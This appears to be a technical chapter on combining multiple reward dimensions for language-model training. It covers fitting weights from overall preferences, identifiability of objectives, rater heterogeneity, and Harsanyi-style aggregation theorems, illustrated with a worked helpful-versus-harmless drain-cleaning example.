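Some agents can also ask the user how to trade off two rewards. When learned rewards conflict, *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) recommends keeping a broad range of possible rewards open and avoiding actions that would make it impossible to act on some of them later. In its example, an assistant books a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought the cheapest. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. Counting a dollar and an hour equally would select the $2 flight, but each of the four is best at some exchange rate consistent with Alice's words and past purchases, so the assistant should ask her before booking.

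## Learning weights and dimensions from overall preferences

When an assistant asks Alice to pick one of several flights, her answer shows how she trades money against time. Developers can collect the same kind of evidence by asking raters which of two responses is better overall. These judgements reflect how much of one quality a rater will give up for another, which separate comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness do not measure.

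A developer who already has a reward model for each dimension can learn the weights from overall comparisons by ordinary regression. Learning the dimensions from the same comparisons has no unique solution without further information.

### Fitting the weights alone

Suppose raters judging overall quality choose y over y' with probability σ(Σ w_k Δu_k), where u_k is the underlying quality on dimension k. The developer can't observe u_k but has fitted reward models r_k = a_k u_k + c_k(x). The shifts cancel in differences, so the log-odds of the overall choice are

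Σ w_k Δu_k = Σ (w_k/a_k) Δr_k.

A logistic regression of overall choices on the reward differences Δr_k therefore estimates the coefficients b_k = w_k/a_k. Each unknown scale a_k scales the reward r_k and divides the coefficient b_k, so it cancels in the sum Σ b_k r_k. The developer can't learn w_k and a_k separately from this regression, but doesn't need to in order to compute the sum.

In the drain example with tripled helpfulness scores, responses A, B and C score 3, 2.7 and 0 for helpfulness and 0, 0.9 and 1 for harmlessness. If the raters give both qualities a weight of 1 in the original units, they choose B over A 69% of the time (log-odds 0.8), B over C 69% (0.8), and A over C 50% (0). Comparing A with C gives 3b₁ − b₂ = 0, and comparing B with A gives −0.3b₁ + 0.9b₂ = 0.8, so b₁ = 1/3 and b₂ = 1. These values also fit the comparison of B with C. Training with them restores the original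 policy, which gives A 24% of the time, B 53% and C 24%.

The overall judgements have their own scale, which depends on how consistent the raters are. This scale multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, so tuning β corrects for it.

The regression estimates only one number per dimension, so it needs fewer labels than training a new reward model. With 1,000 overall labels on each of the three pairs, the standard errors of the two coefficients would be about 0.02 and 0.07. However, the coefficients reflect the trade-off these raters make, and a developer may want a different one, for instance if raters tend to overlook dangers.

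### When the fitted weights mislead

**Dimensions that move together.** Suppose that in every pair the raters see, the more helpful response is also more harmless by the same amount. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. With the original scores, weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) would fit equally well, but on the drain prompt, where the two qualities conflict, they give response A a probability of 24%, 51% and 7% respectively. If the two differences are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the data can determine both weights, but the estimates are noisy. At a correlation of 0.95, the developer needs roughly ten times as many labels for the same precision as with uncorrelated differences. The developer can fix both problems by collecting overall judgements on pairs where the dimensions conflict.

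**Weights that vary by prompt.** Raters may care more about harmlessness when the question involves dangerous chemicals, and the scales a_k may also vary between prompts. A single set of coefficients is then a compromise. The developer can instead let the coefficients depend on the prompt, as ArmoRM does. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes ArmoRM as a multi-objective reward model with 19 interpretable outputs, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A learned network computes a weight for each output from the prompt. Whether a coefficient changed because of w_k or a_k does not matter, since the total depends only on their ratio. But flexible coefficients need more data. Three responses to one prompt have only two independent gaps, so two free weights would fit them whatever the raters chose.

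**Interactions.** Suppose raters judge a response by the product of its helpfulness and harmlessness, so that A, B and C are worth 0, 0.81 and 0. A weighted sum with both coefficients at 1.01 reproduces all three choice frequencies exactly. If we add a response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the weighted sum predicts that raters will choose it over B 77% of the time, but they actually do so only 31% of the time. Reinforcement learning favours responses with unusually high totals, so it may well find responses like this one. Checking the regression on pairs with extreme scores would reveal the error, but checking more pairs like the original three would not.

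Weights can also differ between people, which causes problems that are harder to detect.

### When the dimensions are unknown too

A developer who has only overall comparisons can determine the total t = Σ w_k r_k up to a prompt-dependent shift, as with a single reward model, but not how to split that total into dimensions.

Write the rewards as a vector r and the weights as a vector w. For any invertible matrix M, replace r by Mr and w by M^(−T)w, where M^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse. The new total is

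(M^(−T)w) · (Mr) = wᵀM⁻¹Mr = w · r,

so every choice probability stays the same. For example, take the sum and the difference of the original helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the two new dimensions. The responses A, B and C then score 1, 1.8 and 1 on the sum and 1, 0 and −1 on the difference. Weights of 1 and 0 explain the same choices as equal weights did before. The data are therefore consistent with two equally important dimensions, and also with one important dimension and one that doesn't matter.

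The possible sets of dimensions can differ by more than a matrix transformation. For example, a developer could call response length the first dimension and define the second as the total minus the length. Comparisons from many people with different weights would narrow the possibilities, because each person's total must be a weighted sum of the same few dimensions. However, the developer could still apply an invertible matrix M to the dimensions and M^(−T) to everyone's weights without changing anyone's total.

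Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, say they identify the underlying multi-objective structure from noisy comparisons. Their main identifiability theorem covers only the weights, w. It assumes the reward-difference vector for each pair is known and fits w by logistic regression. This uses a number of comparisons that grows as d log(1/δ)/ε² for d objectives, error ε and failure probability δ. The difference vectors must span all d directions, and Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that feedback on similar trajectories can violate this condition.

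In their main experiment, a simulated thermostat trades energy efficiency against comfort, and the algorithm has access to both rewards. The true weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the average estimate is 0.232 and 0.768. Plain logistic regression does almost as well, with a total error of 0.139 compared with 0.136 for their method. The method also estimates a range of weights by refitting on different parts of the data, which gives a more varied set of policies. But if one set of weights generated all the choices, that range reflects sampling error and would shrink with more data.

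### Letting raters answer "incomparable"

Raters can give more information about the dimensions if they are also allowed to answer "equivalent" or "incomparable", as Drago and colleagues do. Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each of the four answers a score and makes the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of that score.

Let δ_k be the difference between the two options on objective k, in units that make every weight equal to 1. Let S = Σ δ_k be the total difference, and let

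D = √(Σ (δ_k − S/K)²)

measure how far the objectives disagree about the size of the difference. The four scores are

- S/2 for "first is better",
- −S/2 for "second is better",
- α for "equivalent",
- γD + κ for "incomparable".

The constants α and κ measure the rater's general tendency to give each of the last two answers, and γ > 0 measures the rater's sensitivity to conflict. The odds of "first is better" against "second is better" are exp(S), so when the rater states a clear preference, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry on the sum of the objectives.

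The next table applies the model to the original drain scores, with α = 0.1, κ = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with A | 32% | 14% | 24% | 30% |
| A with C | 19% | 19% | 22% | 40% |
| A with an equally good copy of A | 24% | 24% | 27% | 24% |

If raters had only two answers to choose from, they would split evenly between A and C, and also between A and its copy. The fourth answer distinguishes these cases because A and C differ greatly on each objective, even though their totals are equal.

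Fitting the model is harder than fitting Bradley–Terry. The loss for an "incomparable" label is highest when the two options are equal, and it falls as either one becomes more helpful and less harmless than the other, so an optimiser can settle on a local optimum that isn't the best solution. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, any model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has this problem. Their error bound for such a local solution includes a term proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, and more data doesn't reduce this term. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the global optimum.

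### What the four answers determine

With unlimited data, we can recover S for every pair from the odds between the two clear preferences. We can also recover the product γD once we know the rater's general tendency κ. We can separate κ from γD by comparing a pair with another whose differences are a fixed multiple of the first pair's. The model uses nothing about a pair except S and γD, so we cannot detect any change to the objectives that preserves both for every pair.

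Theorem 3.5 of the paper lists these changes, assuming that every objective is a linear function of known features and that the comparisons are varied enough. To be varied enough, comparisons with k features must include at least k(k+1)/2 distinct feature differences. That is 55 differences for ten features and about 8.4 million for 4,096 features, the size of the final layer in a language model such as Llama-3.1-8B.

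With two objectives, two ambiguities remain. The data don't show which objective is which, so the developer may have to swap their names. The data also don't determine the scale of the conflict, because multiplying D by a factor λ and dividing γ by λ leaves γD unchanged. In the drain example, halving the conflict changes A's scores from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25) and C's from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.75), and leaves B at (0.9, 0.9). All three totals stay the same, and the model predicts the same answers if γ is raised from 0.5 to 1.

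The conflict scale affects the policy as soon as the developer asks for unequal weights. A developer who wants only helpfulness would put all the weight on the first objective. With the true scores, A comes first, but with the halved conflict B does, with 0.9 against 0.75. Proposition 3.6 gives the general rule. If the requested weights w sum to 1, training on the learned objectives is equivalent to training on the true objectives with weights

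w̃ = e + λUᵀ(w − e),

where e is the vector of equal weights 1/K and U is a rotation or reflection that leaves e unchanged. Here, the request (1, 0) becomes (3/4, 1/4). If λ were 2 instead, the same request would become (3/2, −1/2), and the policy would actively seek harm. Drago and colleagues prevent this by fixing γ in the fitted model at or above the rater's true value, which keeps λ at 1 or below. The price is that the developer can no longer reach the more extreme trade-offs.

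### Three objectives and a rotation

With three objectives, the ambiguity is much larger. The vectors of differences with a given total S form a plane, and D is the distance from the point in that plane where all three differences are equal. Rotating the plane about that point changes neither S nor D. With two objectives, the vectors form a line, and the only such symmetry is swapping the two differences.

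Take a rotation of 60 degrees and suppose the conflict scale is correct, so that λ = 1. The learned objectives are

- v₁ = (2u₁ + 2u₂ − u₃)/3,
- v₂ = (2u₂ + 2u₃ − u₁)/3,
- v₃ = (2u₃ + 2u₁ − u₂)/3.

They add up to u₁ + u₂ + u₃, as they should. But a developer who asks for weights of (1, 0, 0) is training with (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), which rewards the policy for lowering u₃.

For example, suppose one response scores (1, 1, 1) on the true objectives and another scores (1, 1, 0). The first response dominates the second, but their scores on v₁ are 1 and 4/3, so training on v₁ favours the second. The four-answer data do not reveal this error, because S is 1 and D is 0.82 for both the true differences, (0, 0, 1), and the learned ones, (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

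Theorem 3.7 describes which guarantees still hold for policies that maximise expected reward. Equal weights always lead to the right policies, because rotation doesn't change the sum of the objectives. With two objectives and λ at most 1, every policy that is optimal for some weighting of the learned objectives is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones. With three, the policies are guaranteed to be Pareto optimal only if the requested weights are within 1/√6, about 0.41, of equal weights. The weights (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) are on this boundary, and the 60-degree rotation turns them into (1/2, 1/2, 0).

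Even inside the boundary, the developer gets a reasonable trade-off but not necessarily the requested one. A request for (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) becomes (5/12, 5/12, 1/6), which gives the second objective as much weight as the first. Beyond the boundary, the theorem gives only an approximate guarantee. For the request (1, 0, 0) with λ = 1, no other policy can improve all three objectives by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. The chosen policy could still be far worse than necessary on one objective.

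Drago and colleagues say that these guarantees become vacuous beyond three objectives, and they conjecture that four answers can identify only a limited number of objectives. Their model has another weakness beyond three objectives. D measures disagreement about size, so it can be large even when one option is better on every objective. With two or three objectives, a suitable γ ensures that a clear preference is still more likely than "incomparable" in such cases, but with four or more, no allowed value of γ ensures this.

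The model also assumes that raters answer "incomparable" because objectives conflict, but real raters may do so because the question is ambiguous. It requires the developer to know the number of objectives in advance. If the developer asked raters which response is better on each objective, each learned objective would have its own labels. This would remove the rotation ambiguity and leave only the weights to fit.

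### Dimensions from principal components

Another approach uses a mathematical convention to choose one decomposition. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the features φ(x, y) that a language model computes for each response. For each comparison, it takes the difference z between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction w_i defines a reward w_i · φ(x, y), called a head.

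This convention may not recover the dimensions people have in mind. If the features were helpfulness and harmlessness, with equal variance and a positive correlation, however slight, the components would be their sum and their difference. Rescaling one feature would change the components.

The analysis also makes little use of what raters prefer. It depends on the average of zzᵀ, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in any pair leaves that average unchanged. The labels matter only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. The components therefore mainly describe how the responses in a pair tend to differ. Luo and colleagues motivate the method by deriving an approximate link between preference learning and principal components, but the derivation requires 1 − σ(z) to increase with z near zero, where its slope is −1/4. With the correct sign, their equation's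 only solution is w = 0.

Luo and colleagues note that the sign of each component is arbitrary, so w_i and −w_i are both candidates. They use preferences to adapt the heads to a user, measuring each head's loss on a few of the user's comparisons and giving more weight to heads with lower loss. The table shows accuracy on comparisons that raters judged by one of five criteria, such as humour or scientific rigour. The weights for each criterion were chosen using five comparisons. Both underlying reward models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

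| Reward heads | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head, not adapted | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Principal components did best on both models. But on Gemma-2B, heads drawn at random from a uniform distribution achieved 13.4 points of the 18.6-point gain over the single trained head, so most of the improvement came from adapting the weights to the criterion. Heads can therefore be useful for prediction without corresponding to separate human values.

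Some components correspond to recognisable qualities. On Gemma-2B, one head predicted 96% of the humour comparisons correctly, compared with 69% for the single trained head. Luck in picking the best head can't explain this result, because each criterion had a little over 80 comparisons, and the best of 100 heads guessing at random would reach only about 64%. The same head was also joint best at user-friendliness, so calling it the humour head would be misleading. Luo and colleagues did not examine the heads by hand, and they warn that the method doesn't control what each head means and could capture harmful preferences.

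### Testing whether a label is right

ArmoRM's 19 outputs are named from the start, but an output's name doesn't guarantee that it measures only that quality. If the outputs are mixtures of the named qualities, a regression on overall choices can still recover the right total, because the coefficients adjust to the mixture. The error appears when someone changes a weight. Suppose two outputs are labelled "helpfulness" and "detail" but measure the sum and the difference of helpfulness and harmlessness. If the fitted weights are 1 and 0, helpfulness and harmlessness each have a true weight of 1. Raising the weight on "detail" to 0.5 changes the true weights to 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, so a request for more detail halves the weight on harmlessness.

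Checking whether each output predicts which response people prefer overall is a poor test of what that output measures. In the drain example, a perfect helpfulness score ranks A above B, but 69% of raters prefer B overall, so the test would count a correct score as an error. Conversely, an output that measures length would pass as a helpfulness score wherever longer answers happen to be more helpful.

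A better test uses pairs that differ clearly in the named quality and hardly at all in the others. The developer should test every output on these pairs. If the harmlessness output predicts differences in helpfulness as well as it predicts differences in harmlessness, the labels don't separate the two. An output can fail on ordinary comparisons and pass on these pairs, so a test result means little without a description of the pairs used.

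*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, compares the internal circuits of ArmoRM with those of Skywork, a reward model that gives a single score. ArmoRM uses different circuits for different dimensions, whereas Skywork uses mostly the same circuits for all of them. This suggests that ArmoRM's outputs measure more than one thing, but it doesn't show that their labels are accurate. ArmoRM also rewarded confident wording and formatting, while Skywork penalised them.

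*reward-lens* also gives a reason to be cautious about such explanations. One common method splits a score into contributions from each part of the network, and another replaces a part's activity and measures how the score changes. For ArmoRM, the rank correlation between their results averaged −0.03, so a part that seems to contribute a lot to a score may have little effect on it.

### Groups hidden in pooled comparisons

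All the methods so far assume that one set of weights describes the raters. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), standard reward modelling often treats pooled comparisons as observations of one shared preference and disagreement as random variation around it.

Suppose half the raters care only about helpfulness, with weights of (2, 0), and the other half care only about harmlessness, with weights of (0, 2). On the original drain scores, the first group chooses A over C 88% of the time and the second group does so 12% of the time, so the pooled frequency is 50%. Across both groups, raters choose B over A 65% of the time, and B over C equally often. A regression with both weights at 0.80 fits all three pooled frequencies exactly. From these data, the developer would wrongly conclude that every rater gives the two qualities equal weight.

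*Position*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that this is a structural failure. If groups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons don't determine both each group's size and its preferences, however large the sample. The paper simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. The pooled model's weights are close to zero, and its mean squared error is 0.008 for the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 for the choices within each group. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rises from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups become more diverse.

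The claim about sample size is too strong for some cases. If every rater follows the logistic model exactly, more varied pairs can separate the two populations in the drain example. When a response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness is compared with one that scores 0 on both, the divided population prefers the first 75% of the time and the uniform population 92%. But if two equally large groups have exactly opposite preferences, every comparison splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared, and no choice of pairs can help. Low error on pooled data is therefore not evidence that the model describes any rater.

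Several methods try to recover the differences in preferences that pooling hides. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score and can detect when unrecorded differences between raters or contexts affect the comparisons. Preferences can vary in strength as well as direction, but *MixDPO* (2026) notes that existing methods for diverse preferences generally assume uniform strength.

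Rankings of three or more responses provide information that pairwise comparisons lack. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that, even with unlimited users, binary comparisons can't identify the preferences of hidden user types if each user contributes limited data. Rankings of at least three responses can, even if they are incomplete. For example, suppose half the raters always rank the drain responses A, B, C and the other half always rank them C, B, A. Each pair splits 50–50, as it would if all the raters were indifferent. But indifferent raters would produce all six possible rankings equally often, while these raters produce only two.

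Chidambaram and colleagues use this idea to sort raters into types and train a language model for each. They can also combine these models into a single policy that minimises the largest regret among the types. A developer who wants one policy still has to choose a rule for combining the types, since knowing each type's weights doesn't determine how much that type should count.

*Position* proposes that papers on alignment with diverse preferences disclose the make-up of the groups, the estimated preferences within each group with their uncertainty, the size of the gap that the data leave open, and how far the results depend on the assumed mixture of groups. In the drain example, a paper would report that weights of 0.80 on both qualities fit no better than two opposed groups do.

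## The case for a weighted sum from rational choice

A developer who fits weights to overall preferences assumes that overall quality is a weighted sum. A good fit is weak evidence for this, because raters who multiply two qualities can make choices that a weighted sum reproduces exactly. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that doesn't depend on fit. He considered several individual rankings and one overall ranking, all satisfying standard axioms for choice under risk. He proved that if the overall ranking respects the individual ones, overall utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

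### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A policy is a lottery over responses, so a ranking of lotteries is also a ranking of policies.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the axioms for ranking lotteries. Any two lotteries must be ordered or tied, and the ranking must have no cycles. The ranking must also satisfy independence: if lottery p is better than lottery q, and each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the mixture containing p must be better than the one containing q. Finally, it must be continuous, so that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that any ranking with these properties has a utility function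 such that one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. This function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

In the drain example, we can set the helpfulness utility of A (full instructions) to 1 and that of C (the refusal) to 0. B (instructions with warnings) then has a utility of 0.9 if giving B for certain is exactly as helpful as a 90% chance of giving A and a 10% chance of giving C.

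The remaining premise is a Pareto condition. In the version Pitis uses, two lotteries that are equally good on every dimension must be equally good overall. It follows that

U(p) = c + Σ w_k U_k(p),

where U_k(p) is the expected utility of p on dimension k, U(p) is its overall expected utility and c is a constant.

The proof starts from the Pareto condition, which implies that U(p) can depend on p only through U_1(p), ..., U_K(p), so U(p) = F(U_1(p), ..., U_K(p)) for some function F. Mixing two lotteries mixes their expected utilities in the same proportions, both overall and on each dimension, so the value of F at the mixture is the same mixture of its values at the two original lotteries. F therefore changes at a constant rate along every straight line between attainable points, which means it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

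This version of the Pareto condition allows negative weights. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* uses a stronger version, under which a lottery that dominates another must be better overall. The weights can then all be positive.

Any other rule breaks one of the premises. Suppose a developer multiplies utilities instead of adding them, and the drain prompt has another response, G, with a utility of 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A coin toss between A and C has the same expected utility as G on each dimension. If the developer multiplies the two utilities of each response and then averages over the coin toss, G scores 0.25 and the coin toss scores 0. This breaks the Pareto condition, because the two options are equally good on each dimension. If the developer averages first and then multiplies, the coin toss scores 0.25, while A and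 C each score 0. This breaks independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either one.

A developer might accept the first of these violations, because someone who wants every answer to be both helpful and harmless will prefer G to the coin toss. A defender of the weighted sum would ask what makes G better, and would probably suggest scoring that quality as another dimension.

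KL-regularised training also violates independence. In the drain example, the trained policy mixes answers A, B and C and has a net value of 1.34, which is higher than always answering B (0.70) or always answering A or C (−0.10). Harsanyi's theorem can therefore support only the reward term of the training objective, not the KL penalty.

### From people to qualities

Harsanyi's theorem was about people, and he offered it as a defence of utilitarianism. Replacing the people with qualities of a response makes some of its premises easier to accept and others harder.

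Unlike a person, helpfulness has no preferences between lotteries, so somebody has to judge whether a coin toss between full instructions and a refusal is as helpful as a guarantee of partial instructions. Raters almost never face that question, and it isn't obvious that they would answer it consistently.

However, one familiar objection to the Pareto condition for lotteries does not apply when the condition covers objectives rather than people. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the condition. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets everything, both have the same prospects, yet one will end up with nothing. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no claim to equal treatment, so it is not unfair when one of them does badly.

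The Pareto condition can also fail if the list of dimensions is incomplete. If honesty matters but nobody scores it, two responses with the same helpfulness and harmlessness can differ in overall quality.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) describes this observer as a risk-neutral decision-maker who gives each person's position the same probability. The argument doesn't carry over to qualities such as harmlessness, because the observer could not turn out to be a quality. Trade-offs between qualities are easier to judge, though, because a single rater can say how much helpfulness is worth a given loss of harmlessness, whereas comparing one person's gain with another's loss is notoriously difficult.

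### Additive independence

Decision theorists have a parallel result for options with several attributes. Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a standard tool in their 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives. It requires additive independence, which means that the value of a lottery depends only on the separate probabilities of each attribute's levels, not on which levels occur together.

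For two attributes, let x₀ and y₀ be reference levels. A coin toss between (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) gives each attribute the same probabilities as a coin toss between (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). If the two tosses are equally good, then

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀),

so utility is a function of x plus a function of y.

This result is weaker than Harsanyi's. If each dimension depends on one attribute, two lotteries with the same probabilities on every attribute also have the same expected utility on every dimension, so his Pareto condition implies additive independence. The reverse doesn't hold, because additive independence lets the developer apply any function to each score before adding, while Harsanyi's theorem allows only a change of zero and unit.

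The condition fails when helpfulness makes a harmful answer worse. Suppose a user wants to get rid of foxes in the garden. A response can recommend fencing or poison, and it can be vague or detailed. A developer might value the four combinations like this:

| | Fencing | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | −1 |
| Detailed | 1 | −5 |

A coin toss between detailed fencing advice and vague poison advice is worth 0 on average, while one between vague fencing advice and detailed poison advice is worth −2.5. Both give a detailed answer half the time and recommend poison half the time, so additive independence would make them equally good.

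No weighted sum of "detailed" and "recommends fencing" can rank all four responses correctly. A positive weight on detail ranks detailed poison advice above vague poison advice, and a negative weight ranks vague fencing advice above detailed fencing advice. The weight a regression would choose depends on the dataset. If detail is equally common in both kinds of advice and one response in ten recommends poison, a least-squares fit gives detail a weight of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. If more than a fifth of the responses recommend poison, the weight is negative.

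The developer can fix this by measuring harm differently. If harmlessness is 0 for both fencing answers, −1 for the vague poison advice and −6 for the detailed version, while detail still adds 1 to helpfulness, the totals are 0, 1, −1 and −5, as required. Whether additive independence holds thus depends on how the developer defines the attributes. Raters may supply scores that can be added if they estimate how much damage a response could do, but not if they only mark whether it recommends something harmful.

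### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when one reward function can replace several for agents that take many steps. Let J_k(π) be the expected discounted total of reward k under policy π. They define an objective as any rule that turns J_1, ..., J_K into a complete ranking of policies. A single reward expresses the objective if its expected discounted total ranks all policies in the same order. The reward must be Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action.

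They prove that if any such reward exists, some weighted sum Σ w_k R_k is also such a reward. It follows that a single reward can express an objective that ranks policies by a non-linear function of the J_k only if a linear function gives the same ranking. They apply this result to four rules.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, using later ones only to break ties | All rewards that distinguish between policies give the same ranking or its exact reverse |
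| Max-min | By the lowest of the policy's expected totals | One reward is never above the others, whatever the policy |
| Counting thresholds | By the number of rewards that reach their thresholds | Every policy reaches the same thresholds |
| Constraint | By the second reward, once the first reaches a threshold | Both rewards rank policies alike, no policy exceeds the threshold, or no policy falls below it |

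When each response is its own episode, the result follows from the same reasoning as Harsanyi's theorem. In the drain example, A and C are each worth 0 under max-min and a coin toss between them is worth 0.5, but any single reward that gives A and C the same value must also give the coin toss that value. The proof is harder with many steps because there can be infinitely many trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply directly.

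The setting requires the single reward to reproduce the entire ranking of policies, which is one limit on what a developer should infer. If the developer only cares which policy comes first, the problem is easy, because any deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking more informative because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

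The other is that their objectives combine averages over a policy's behaviour. A developer can instead train on the lower of the two scores for each response, which is already a single reward, worth 0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. The theorem doesn't rule out this reward, because its average is not a function of the two average scores. Like the product of each response's scores, it violates the Pareto condition for lotteries but satisfies independence.

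The distinction matters more in tasks with many steps. Skalse and Abate also show that no Markovian reward can represent a non-linear function of a trajectory's total return. A developer can make an agent cautious about the harm in each answer by applying a non-linear function to that answer's score, but can't use a Markovian reward to make it cautious about the total harm over a long task.

### Different discount rates and different beliefs

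A weighted sum can lead an agent to keep abandoning its plan if objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for ever has a total value of 1.00, working for ever has 3.00, and playing once before working for ever has 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the calculation is the same, so it plays again, and it ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the three plans.

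Pitis proves that this conflict is general. Suppose every objective satisfies the expected-utility axioms and is dynamically consistent, meaning that preferences about tomorrow's actions don't change between today and tomorrow. If the objectives' discount factors may differ, no overall ranking can always have both properties and satisfy the Pareto condition, apart from technical exceptions. The proof applies Harsanyi's weighted sum before and after one step. Comparing the results shows that every objective with a non-zero weight must have the same discount factor as the overall ranking.

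Pitis avoids this problem by letting rewards depend on history, using one extra parameter per objective. In the example, the original plan remains best if the weight of play relative to work is multiplied by 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, at each step. On the second day, play is then worth 0.28 and work 0.30, so the agent works. The problem doesn't affect a model trained on single responses, but it would affect a coding agent whose developer discounts user satisfaction steeply and security risks hardly at all.

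Different beliefs cause a similar problem. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines that Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. But if the robot looks first and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities, it always shares the cake when Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds. At every other weight, at least one of them expects less than 27.

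Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to the robot's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought a red cake was nine times as likely as Bob did, then seeing a red cake changes the ratio of their weights to nine to one in her favour. If everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

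This result suits people bargaining over a machine, but it's much less convincing when the objectives are qualities of a response. Helpfulness raters and harmlessness raters may disagree about how many people with blocked drains will mix dangerous chemicals. If the developer followed Critch's rule, harmlessness would lose weight whenever the harmlessness raters forecast poorly, although their forecasting skill has nothing to do with how much harm matters. Greaves mentions economists who hold that individuals are the final authority on their tastes but not on matters of fact. A developer who agrees can keep the weights fixed and give all raters the same information about likely users. Pitis likewise suggests evaluating every objective with one set of probabilities.

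### Choice frequencies and lottery utilities

The scores in the drain example have so far represented utilities defined by lotteries. Bradley–Terry scores instead reflect agreement among raters, and the gaps between them need not be proportional to gaps in lottery utility.

Suppose B leaves out a step that few raters notice but that many users would need. Raters choose A over B only 52.5% of the time, so B's Bradley–Terry score for helpfulness is 0.9. But after careful thought, they might consider B only as helpful as a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C, which would give it a lottery utility of 0.4. If the same happens with harmlessness, because the warnings reassure raters more than they protect users, B's total falls from 1.8 to 0.8. B then ranks first by the sum of the Bradley–Terry scores but last by the sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

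*Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2018) examines when choice frequencies follow lottery utilities. In a Fechner model, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities. If raters chose between lotteries this way, with expected utilities and the logistic function, each reward model would be a lottery utility with an unknown scale and shift. Harsanyi's sum would then also be a weighted sum of reward models.

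These models predict that if two lotteries share a component, replacing it with the same alternative in both should not change how often people choose one lottery over the other. Ryan reports that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden firmly rejected this prediction in an experiment. The result is hard to interpret because the prediction assumes both expected utility and noise that depends only on utility differences.

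Ryan therefore splits the prediction into two weaker conditions that researchers can test separately. The condition on noise implies that raters choose A over a coin toss between A and C as often as they choose the coin toss over C. If A and C have helpfulness utilities of 1 and 0 and the noise is logistic, both rates are 62%. If the rates differ but expected utility holds, each quality still has a lottery utility, and the Bradley–Terry scores are a distorted version of it. If expected utility fails, Harsanyi's premise fails, and no change of scale can repair it.

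Some evidence suggests that the problem lies in the assumed form of the noise. In *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models* (Pan, 2022), people made repeated pairwise choices. The results went against the Fechner hypothesis but supported models in which choice probabilities depend on the two options' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in some other way. In such models, equal utility gaps can produce different choice frequencies in different parts of the scale. It is unclear how far this applies to judgements about chatbot answers.

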